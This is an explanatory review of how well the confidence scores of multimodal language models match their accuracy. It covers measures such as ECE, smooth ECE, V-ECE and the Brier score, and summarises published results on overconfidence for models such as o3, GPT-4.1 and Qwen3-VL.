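# Calibration of Confidence in Multimodal Language Models, Overall and by Subgroup

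## What does it mean for a multimodal model's confidence to be calibrated?

A multimodal language model takes images (sometimes video) as well as text and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph and ask what bird is sitting on the railing, or a bar chart and ask in which year sales peaked. Recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, as do open models such as Qwen3-VL. Researchers also call these models vision-language models, VLMs, LVLMs or MLLMs. The models make mistakes, so it helps to give each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

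Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the common design for multimodal language models in *Instinct vs. Reflection*. A vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers, feeds a language model through a small connecting network. The language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step.

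An older kind of multimodal model matches images to text but doesn't write any. In CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, one network turns the image into a vector and another does the same for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a gull" or "a photo of a heron". The model picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's. Its confidence comes from converting the similarity scores into probabilities over a list of labels fixed in advance. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) compares both kinds of model and has to score them differently, using vector similarity for the matching models and token probabilities or self-reported scores for those that write. A written answer has no ready-made probability of this kind. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, the simplest being that many different strings express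 the same answer.

### Confidence, correctness and the signed gap

Each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Deciding which is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers need a marking rule. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct only if another model judges that it meets every criterion in a human-written rubric. A more lenient rule would raise accuracy without changing the tested model's confidence, so a calibration figure always depends on the marking rule.

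Suppose a model answers 100 questions, some about photographs and some about charts, and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 40 of its answers and 0.6 to the other 60. If it is calibrated, about 36 of the 40 and 36 of the 60 will be right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value c that the model uses. If only 30 of the 40 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, because its accuracy is 75% and its confidence is 90%. It is underconfident at the 0.6 level if 42 of the 60 are right, which is an accuracy of 70%.

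The signed gap is accuracy minus average confidence. It is −0.15 for the 40 answers at one confidence level and +0.10 for the 60 at the other. Over all 100 answers the gaps cancel to zero (72 right, average confidence 0.72), although the model is miscalibrated at both levels. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), prevents this cancellation by averaging absolute gaps over bins of answers with similar confidence.

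Published tests of multimodal models mostly report overconfidence, but underconfidence also occurs. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to photographs and asked five small open models to identify the object inside a red box from four options. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, SmolVLM2-2.2B had an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.70, a gap (accuracy minus confidence) of +0.16. Fauzan and Surya call this model underconfident throughout. That seems slightly too strong, because on a blank grey image its accuracy was 0.25 and its confidence 0.38, so the sign of the gap depends on which images one averages over.

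### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check, because wrong answers get the same score as right ones. Its confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This model's AUROC is 0.5, the same as ranking answers at random.

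A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the same model assigns 0.99 confidence to each of its 70 right answers and 0.90 to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, and anyone who knew to set a cut-off between those two values could remove every error. But its average confidence is about 0.96, while its accuracy is 0.70. A reader who took the 0.90 scores at face value would expect 90% of those answers to be right, when all of them are wrong.

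Something close to the first case turns up in practice. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, had two sizes of Qwen3-VL write down their confidence on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, was right 92% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.025, which looks excellent. Its AUROC was 0.517. The 8-billion-parameter version had nearly the same accuracy, 91%, and an ECE of 0.332, more than ten times as large, so accuracy says little about calibration either. (With 91% of answers right, overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error. Most of it must be confidence that was too low.)

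### Three sources of confidence

Token confidence uses probabilities that the model already computes. For multiple-choice image questions, Dang and colleagues divide the probability of each option letter at the answer position by the total for all the option letters. Suppose a chart question has four options and the model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens. Dividing by the letters' total of 0.80 gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. The model's answer is A, with a token confidence of 0.75.

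Longer answers need a rule for combining the uncertainties of their tokens. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) uses either the average uncertainty over the answer or the uncertainty of its most uncertain token. Such a score mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may give nearly all its probability to answers saying that sales peaked in 2019, but split it among answers that begin "2019", "In 2019" and "The peak year was".

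Reading these numbers takes no extra computation when they come from the run that produced the answer. But models usually answer at a low temperature, a setting that makes them stick to their most probable tokens, and nearly all probabilities then look extreme. Across twelve open models, Seifi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.62 on short answers using the numbers from the original run, and 0.75 using those from a second run at a higher temperature, which doubles the computation.

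The larger obstacle is that the vendor of a closed model decides whether to release token probabilities, whereas anyone can read them from an open model. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Claude never returned them and that Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. GPT models kept returning them for longer, but *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requesting them through GPT-6 Astra's interface produced an error message. Outsiders therefore cannot compute token confidence for several of the strongest models.

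Stated confidence needs no such access. The prompt asks the model to follow its answer with a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is correct, and a script reads the number and divides it by 100. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model that follows the instruction, though SmolVLM2 never produced a readable number for Fauzan and Surya. The wording of the request can change the stated confidence. In nearly opaque fog, where Qwen3-VL-2B got 22% of a set of 300 questions right, three phrasings produced average stated confidences of 0.90, 0.73 and 0.96. The phrasing that told the model to give a low number if the image was unclear produced the highest average.

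A model's stated confidence may also reflect little of the reasoning that led to its answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it trained further for calibration. They hid increasing amounts of each model's written reasoning before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly, then rose again when all the reasoning was hidden. They also searched the reasoning for phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and measured confidence just before and after them. In the original model, the two values differed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases, and neither model showed a consistent drop. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions, without checking the particular answer. The two models are small and closely related, so these results may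 not hold for the largest models.

Agreement confidence is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. To measure it, one runs the same question several times with some randomness switched on and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If seven of ten runs put the sales peak in 2019, the answer 2019 gets 0.7. This method needs only the answers, so it works on closed models, but Seifi and colleagues found that methods based on five or ten extra samples take 6 to 11 times as much computation as a single answer. Free text also needs a second model to judge which answers are equivalent. An error that the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 1. Short answers make this problem worse, because models often give the same one on every run. In the same experiments, ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on multiple-choice questions, compared with more than five on free-form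 ones.

No source of confidence scores is best in every case. Seifi and colleagues found that token-based scores ranked right answers above wrong ones nearly as well as the best sampling method on short answers (0.75 against 0.76), but were close to chance on long ones (0.57), where sampling reached 0.74. Confidence that the model stated as a number scored around 0.6 on this measure at every length. P(true), a hybrid method that shows the model its own answer and takes the probability of the token for "true", did best on answers of about a sentence, but it needs token probabilities and a second run.

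### What images add

A model can answer a question about a picture wrongly because it misreads the picture or because it reasons badly from what it read. For example, a model might have to work out from a bar chart how much sales rose from 2018 to 2019. If it reads the 2019 bar as 40 when it stands at 60, that is a perception error, and the answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. If it reads both bars correctly but subtracts wrongly, that is a reasoning error. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) sorts failures by hand along these lines, and also distinguishes between faulty deductions from what the image shows and slips in purely textual steps such as arithmetic.

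The mix of errors depends heavily on the questions. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 failed answers by current models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture does not show (such as a hidden object, a motive or an earlier event) and only 5% to reasoning. But their benchmark deliberately excludes calculation and specialist knowledge, so reasoning would probably account for a much larger share of errors on chart or geometry problems.

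A single confidence score covers both kinds of failure. Xiao and colleagues object that it hides where the error lies, and *HumblePRM* (2026) raises the same objection. A low score on the sales question might call for a closer crop of the chart or for redoing the subtraction, and the score doesn't show which.

A model can also give a plausible answer about an image without using the image, because it has learned what usually goes together. The fluency of the answer does not show whether this has happened. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, give the example of a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, which a model may call a parrot because pirates are usually shown with parrots. They tested eleven open models on several hundred such conflicts, all of them cases where the model gave the expected answer when it had no image. With the image present, the models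 still gave the expected answer between 18% and 36% of the time, depending on the model.

High confidence doesn't necessarily mean that a model used the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) measures how much a model's output changes when the part of the image relevant to the question is blurred. Its examples include questions that three models all got wrong with token confidence above 0.99, even though blurring the relevant region changed almost nothing. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often. A second test suggests that the vision encoder registers the blur but that this information mostly doesn't affect the answer. On 83 questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's output had barely responded to the blur, a simple classifier using the vision encoders of six models could tell blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, while the models'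 top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

The extreme case is a model that receives no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Fauzan and Surya tested a similar case by giving Qwen3-VL-2B blank grey images. It chose the right option 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, with an average token confidence of 0.82 and a stated confidence of 0.90. A calibrated model's confidence would have been near 0.25. Yet when the options included one for an image too unclear to decide, the same model picked it on 85% of the blank images, so its confidence scores did not reflect a lack of visual information that it could report when given that option.

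### Who uses the number, and on which inputs

A clinician may reasonably spend less time on a suggested finding with a confidence of 0.95 than on one with 0.55. An automated system can instead accept answers above a confidence cut-off and pass the rest to a person, a further check or a stronger model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* simulates this approach for text, using a cheap verifier's verdict when its probability is decisive and GPT-6 Astra's verdict otherwise.

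A group is a set of inputs that share some property, such as the type of question, the type of image or the age of the person shown. MMStar, one of the benchmarks that Zhang uses, sorts its questions into six categories, from coarse perception to mathematics. Groups can overlap, since a question about a chart may also need arithmetic. Every quantity above, from accuracy to the signed gap, can be computed within a single group. If the model in the example is overconfident on charts, a cut-off of 0.9 will let through more wrong chart readings than the person who set it expected, even if it works well on photographs.

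## How is calibration error measured, and what does the number miss?

Perfect calibration means that P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that no finite test can check this directly. Token confidence can take any value, so a test of 1,000 questions may include only one answer with a confidence of 0.8731, and that answer is simply right or wrong. What researchers try to estimate is the average distance from perfect calibration:

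calibration error = E[ |P(correct | C) − C| ]

Here C is the confidence of a randomly chosen answer, and E is the average over all the answers the model might give.

### ECE by hand

The usual estimate sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about pictures. Its confidences, in order, are 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 (four times) and 1.00 (twice). Seven answers are wrong: the one at 0.25, both at 0.50, and one each at 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. With five bins of equal width, the lowest is empty and the others look like this:

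| Bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.93 | −0.23 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the top bin's point lies far below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the lowest occupied bin's point lies above it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a careful author prints a histogram of the confidences next to it.

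Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

The sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. For the 20 answers, the sum is (2/20 × 0.20) + (4/20 × 0) + (4/20 × 0.05) + (10/20 × 0.23) = 0.145. The signed gap over all 20 answers is only −0.085, because underconfidence in the lower bins offsets part of the overconfidence in the top bin.

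Weather forecasters were already tabulating forecasts against outcomes in this way in 1920. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE to machine learning in a 2014 preprint, although later papers usually cite their 2015 conference paper. ECE became the standard measure for neural networks after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used it to show that the image and document classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated.

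### The choice of bins

ECE depends on where the bin boundaries lie. Cutting each of the five bins in half raises the ECE of the same 20 answers from 0.145 to 0.22. Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, because gaps of opposite sign that used to offset each other now count separately. (Narrow bins also inflate ECE by chance when they hold few answers.)

ECE also depends on which bin receives a confidence that falls exactly on a boundary. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues put a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin that ends there, whereas *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts it in the bin that starts there. With ten bins, switching from the first rule to the second raises the ECE of the 20 answers from 0.22 to 0.27. The choice matters most for stated confidence, since models tend to write round numbers. The first rule also leaves a confidence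 of exactly 0 without a bin.

Most equal-width bins are of little use when a model is confident. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observe that one or two crowded top bins typically contribute most of the ECE, while the bottom bins hold too few answers to measure anything. Their adaptive calibration error uses equal-mass bins, which hold the same number of answers each. For the example, four equal-mass bins of five answers give an error of 0.15.

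To compare the two schemes, Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods for an image classifier by calibration error, varying the number of bins from 10 to 50. The average correlation between rankings made with different numbers of bins was 0.59 for equal-mass measures and 0.37 for equal-width ones. Equal-mass bins are clearly better on this test, but even with them, the number of bins often determines which method ranks higher.

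Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, rather than the weighted average of the gaps. It is meant for high-risk uses, where a severe error at one confidence level matters even if few answers fall there. For the 20 answers, it is 0.23 with five bins but 0.65 with ten, because one of the ten bins holds only a single answer, which is correct and has a confidence of 0.35. The measure is therefore of little use unless every bin holds a reasonable number of answers.

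### Smooth ECE

ECE can change sharply with the number of bins. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.501 to 50 right answers and 0.499 to 50 wrong ones. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two sets and ECE is 0.499. With fifteen, the two sets share a bin and ECE is 0. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) introduces a measure without such jumps.

Smooth ECE takes correctness minus confidence for every answer and averages these differences around each confidence level, using a bell curve to give more weight to answers whose confidence is closer to that level. It then averages the absolute values of the results over all levels, giving more weight to levels with more answers nearby. Widening the curve never increases the error, so there is exactly one width at which the error equals the width itself, and Błasiok and Nakkiran use that width.

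Smooth ECE provably lies between d/2 and 2√d, where d is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, moving every confidence by 0.001 to 0.5 is enough, so d is at most 0.001 and smooth ECE is at most about 0.063.

Two published smooth ECE figures may not be comparable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the smoothing width at 0.05 so that its numbers resemble ECE with bins of that size, which weakens the guarantee. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure with the same name, which smooths the outcomes and uses a fixed width of 0.01.

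Smoothing is also unnecessary when confidence takes only a few values. Błasiok and Nakkiran consider one bin per value very reasonable for Finnish rain forecasts issued in multiples of 10%. Agreement confidence from ten runs also takes only the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, describe a bin in which half the answers have a confidence of 0.35 and half have 0.65, while the true accuracy is 0.5 at both levels. The bin's average confidence is also 0.5, so it adds nothing to ECE, although every score is off by 0.15. Ten equal-width bins would separate the two scores, but equal-mass bins might not, because they become wide where answers are scarce. Errors can also cancel across groups of questions, when the model is overconfident on one group and underconfident on another at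 the same confidence level.

As a remedy, Torabian and Urner propose the probability deviation error, which compares each score with the accuracy of its bin. It gives the correct value of 0.15 in their example, and in their simulations it was mostly closer to the truth than ECE, provided the bins held enough answers. But it still uses one accuracy figure for every confidence level in a bin. It would therefore also give 0.15 to a perfectly calibrated model whose answers at 0.35 are right 35% of the time and whose answers at 0.65 are right 65% of the time, because the accuracy of the whole bin is again 0.5.

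### V-ECE

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by estimating how much a good recalibration would improve the scores. It divides the test answers into five parts and uses four to fit a function that predicts the probability that an answer is right from its confidence. (The default function combines temperature scaling, which makes all confidences sharper or flatter by one fitted number, with a set of small decision trees.) On the fifth part, it uses only the direction of the function's correction. Each answer contributes confidence minus correctness if the function's prediction is below the model's confidence, and correctness minus confidence if it is above. Each part is held out once, and the estimate is the average of all the contributions.

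Suppose ten held-out answers have a confidence of 0.93 and seven are right. If the fitted function is below 0.93, each wrong answer contributes 0.93 and each right one −0.07, so the average is (3 × 0.93 − 7 × 0.07) / 10 = 0.23, which is the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. If the function is mistakenly above 0.93, the average is −0.23. Getting the direction wrong can only lower the estimate, so V-ECE is, on average over repeated samples, no larger than the true error, whereas binned ECE usually overestimates it.

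The same calculation splits the error into overconfidence, which is the sum of the contributions where the function lies below the model's confidence, and underconfidence, which is the sum of the rest. ECE is the same for a model with 0.10 of overconfidence and no underconfidence as for one with 0.05 of each, but the two models need different corrections.

Berta and colleagues measure overconfidence relative to whichever of two outcomes the model favours. If an answer has a confidence of 0.3 and a true accuracy of 0.5, the model favours "wrong" with a probability of 0.7, when the true probability of "wrong" is 0.5. They would count this as overconfidence, although the signed gap is +0.2, which is underconfidence in the ordinary sense. Their main theorem also covers a version that follows the sign of the gap, which seems the more natural choice for answers with confidence below 0.5.

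Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. For the absolute error that ECE targets, the default version of V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins, and more accurate than eleven other estimators. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same answers overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error. In problems with three or more classes, it was the most accurate estimator by a clear margin for checking the probabilities of all classes at once.

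Confidence in a single answer is a two-outcome problem (right or wrong), so the first result is the relevant one. It supports V-ECE as a cautious lower estimate and suggests that equal-mass ECE is better than its reputation. Neither conclusion is certain to carry over to multimodal models, because the classifiers tested were mostly well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and the smallest test set had 915 items.

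### The Brier score

Even a perfect estimate of calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, even though its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of (confidence − correctness)² over all answers, where correctness is 1 or 0. Lower is better. It splits into three terms:

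Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

calibration = Σ (n_k / N) × (c_k − a_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − ā)²

uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

The sums run over the distinct confidence values c_k. The model assigns c_k to n_k answers and gets a share a_k of them right, and the base rate ā is the share of all answers that are right. The calibration term, which many papers call reliability, averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, whereas ECE averages the absolute gaps. Resolution is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Grouping the answers into bins first makes the decomposition only approximate.

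The earlier model got 30 of 40 answers right at a confidence of 0.9 and 42 of 60 at 0.6, for a base rate of 0.72. The calibration term is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015, resolution is 0.4 × 0.03² + 0.6 × 0.02² = 0.0006, and uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The Brier score is therefore 0.015 − 0.0006 + 0.2016 = 0.216. If the model reported 0.72 for every answer, it would score 0.2016, which is slightly better. Accuracy at its two confidence levels differs so little (0.75 against 0.70) that the resolution term is smaller than the calibration term.

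The Brier score has its own drawback, because its uncertainty term changes with accuracy, from 0.25 for a model that is right half the time to 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. A better model or easier questions can therefore lower the Brier score without any improvement in the confidence scores.

### A low ECE with a worse Brier score

ECE and the Brier score can rank real confidence scores in opposite orders. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence from small text-only Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and each label stood for a fixed probability. Agreement confidence came from ten sampled answers. The third signal came from a probe, a simple classifier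 that reads the model's internal activations before the model starts to answer. All three were available for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of them right.

| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement confidence | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

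Stated confidence has the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Compared with agreement confidence, its calibration term is about 0.006 better, but its resolution is 0.032 worse. Always reporting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on that by 15% and agreement confidence by 28%.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE to stated confidence staying near the base rate. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and task, and in nine of them stated confidence never rose above 0.5. A user who accepted only answers with confidence above 0.5 would have received none in those nine combinations, regardless of the ECE.

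Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each signal within each combination first, so these scores are not the models' raw output. Recalibration pulls an uninformative score towards the base rate, which probably explains much of the low ECE. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, which would have looked very overconfident on questions this hard. The models are small, but the arithmetic behind the reversal applies to any model, with or without images.

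The table also shows how much the number of bins can matter on real data. The probe is clearly worse than stated confidence with 15 bins but almost equal to it with 10.

### What to report beside ECE

An ECE of 0.04 means little without the number of answers, their accuracy and the binning scheme, which includes the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of answers, and which bin gets a boundary value. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average, and a reliability diagram with a histogram shows at which confidence levels the errors occur. ECE does not measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this, and the Brier score reflects both this and calibration.

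For multiple-choice questions, ECE also doesn't account for the probabilities of the options the model didn't choose. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes two models that report the same top probability for "no creature" in front of a car but divide the rest differently between "person" and "animal". Their ECE is the same, though a driver would want the car to react differently.

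*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, on an image classifier for tissue samples, is a recent example of fuller reporting. It gives ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, maximum calibration error, the Brier score with its three terms, and the calibration slope, which needs no bins. The slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the model's probability. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that two recalibration methods were hard to compare using smooth ECE plots alone. It similarly recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, a property closely related to resolution.

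Evaluations also need a stated rule for missing confidences. A model may refuse to give a number, or write one that a script can't read or could misread ("1" might mean 1% or certainty). Dropping those answers changes the set of questions, possibly in different ways for each method. Ghosh and colleagues had usable stated confidence for 1,166 test items and agreement confidence for 2,451. The two ECEs on these unequal sets were 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. The larger difference appeared only on the 842 questions that had every signal. Those questions came from only ten of the thirty combinations of model and task, so they may not be typical either. It is safest to compare methods on the shared questions and to report, for each method, how many answers lacked a confidence and how accurate those answers were.

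Replacing missing confidence values with a default can distort ECE considerably. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers lack a confidence value, and 40% of those are correct. If no other answers share their bin, assigning them all a confidence of 0.5 adds 0.02 to ECE, while assigning them all 1 adds 0.12.

A model can state its confidence in the requested format without giving useful values. The one Qwen2.5 model without instruction training followed the five-label format at least 99% of the time but almost exclusively used "certain" and "no idea". Ghosh and colleagues had decided in advance to require at least three distinct values, so they excluded the model's stated confidence on every task.

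## How well calibrated are current multimodal models overall?

On hard questions, most multimodal models tested give a stated confidence far above their accuracy. In the broadest test, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prompted 15 models to reason step by step and finish with an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They then computed expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins.

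The study used five benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has difficult questions about images from many academic subjects, here with ten options each. VideoMMMU covers instructional videos, from which each model saw 32 frames. Visual SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and MathVista and MathVision contain math problems with diagrams. Most of the models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them mainly to follow requests. Four others had extra training to reason in text, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can also reason with the image itself.

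| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | VideoMMMU ECE (three parts) | Visual SimpleQA ECE | MathVista ECE | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 0.047 | 0.05–0.09 | 0.085 | 0.242 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 69% | 0.174 | 0.13–0.29 | 0.069 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70% | 0.245 | 0.20–0.47 | 0.145 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.321 | 0.23–0.55 | 0.275 | 0.485 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54% | 0.392 | 0.16–0.44 | 0.371 | 0.466 | 0.580 |
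| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 39% | 0.496 | 0.24–0.55 | 0.252 | 0.418 | 0.660 |

The eight instruction-tuned models tested on MMMU-Pro all had an ECE above 0.25 on it and above 0.4 on both mathematics benchmarks. Only o3 was close to calibrated on most of the tests.

### Confidence that barely moves

GPT-4.1 apparently stated about 96% confidence on average, however hard the questions were. This estimate comes from its published accuracy and ECE. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE gives an upper limit on average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, the sum equals its average confidence. For GPT-4.1, the sum stayed between 95.7% and 97.4% across the video and mathematics benchmarks and three versions of MMMU-Pro, while accuracy ranged from 41% to 75%. Its ECE therefore depends mostly on how hard the benchmark is.

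By the same arithmetic, o3 did lower its confidence on harder questions. On the easiest part of VideoMMMU, it was right 75% of the time with an ECE of 0.073, so its average confidence was at least 0.67. On the hardest part, it was right 42% of the time with an ECE of 0.092, so its average confidence was at most 0.51.

o3 also separated right answers from wrong ones better than most. Its AUROC on MMMU-Pro was 0.80, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

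Xuan and colleagues attribute the good results of o3 and o4-mini to reasoning with images. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Only two models in the test had this ability, both came from OpenAI, and OpenAI has not published training details for either, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. The two models also differed from each other on MathVision, where o4-mini's ECE was three times that of o3, though their accuracies were close (52% and 56%).

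### Questions printed inside the image

In one version of MMMU-Pro, the question and its options appear only as text within the image. All 14 models tested on both versions were less accurate and worse calibrated on the image-only version. ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.077 for o3, from 0.321 to 0.373 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.496 to 0.516 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

InternVL3-78B had the largest increase in ECE when it read the question from pixels, from 0.387 to 0.496. Its accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, 10.6 percentage points, so its confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Its AUROC stayed at 0.63 or 0.64, so its confidence was no worse at ranking its answers.

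As a partial remedy, Xuan and colleagues propose asking the model for its confidence in two stages. The model first describes the image in detail and rates its confidence in that description. It then answers the question and states a final confidence that takes the earlier rating into account. They tested this on the image versions of problems from IsoBench, a benchmark that poses each problem as both a picture and text. ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365 for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and from 0.467 to 0.424 for the 7B version.

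These gains are modest. A simpler method, which asks the model to rate its answer in a second turn, already lowered ECE to 0.402 and 0.436. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 53.7% to 57.0% with two-stage prompting. That accounts for about half of its improvement in ECE, since the ECE of a model that stays overconfident falls when it gets more answers right.

### What reasoning does to each kind of confidence

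All of these results come from models that reasoned before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested the effect of that reasoning by running four open models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL) with and without an instruction to think step by step. The benchmarks were MathVista, the question-in-image version of MMMU-Pro, OK-VQA (which requires outside knowledge), and a set of pet photographs to be sorted by breed. This gives 16 pairs of model and dataset.

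For each pair they measured three kinds of confidence. Token confidence was the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Agreement confidence came from ten sampled answers. For the self-report, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was confident, and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Averaging their published ECEs over the 16 pairs gives the following:

| Kind of confidence | Average ECE without reasoning | Average ECE with reasoning | Pairs in which reasoning lowered ECE |
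|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.245 | 0.322 | 3 of 16 |
| Yes/no self-report | 0.341 | 0.327 | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement confidence | 0.337 | 0.236 | 16 of 16 |

Token confidence was usually the best-calibrated measure without reasoning, and agreement confidence was usually the best with reasoning. The best average ECE was almost the same in both cases, but agreement confidence requires ten answers instead of one. For InternVL3-9B, token confidence without reasoning had a lower ECE on every dataset than any of the three measures with reasoning. Agreement confidence remained poorly calibrated on the hardest benchmark, MMMU-Pro, where its ECE with reasoning was between 0.28 and 0.54.

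The proposed explanation for why reasoning makes token confidence less reliable is that the reasoning text already states the answer. If a model writes that an object in a picture seems to be three inches long, it is then almost certain to answer "3", even if the correct length is 2. The token's high probability mostly reflects agreement with the preceding text, and is only weak evidence that the model read the picture correctly.

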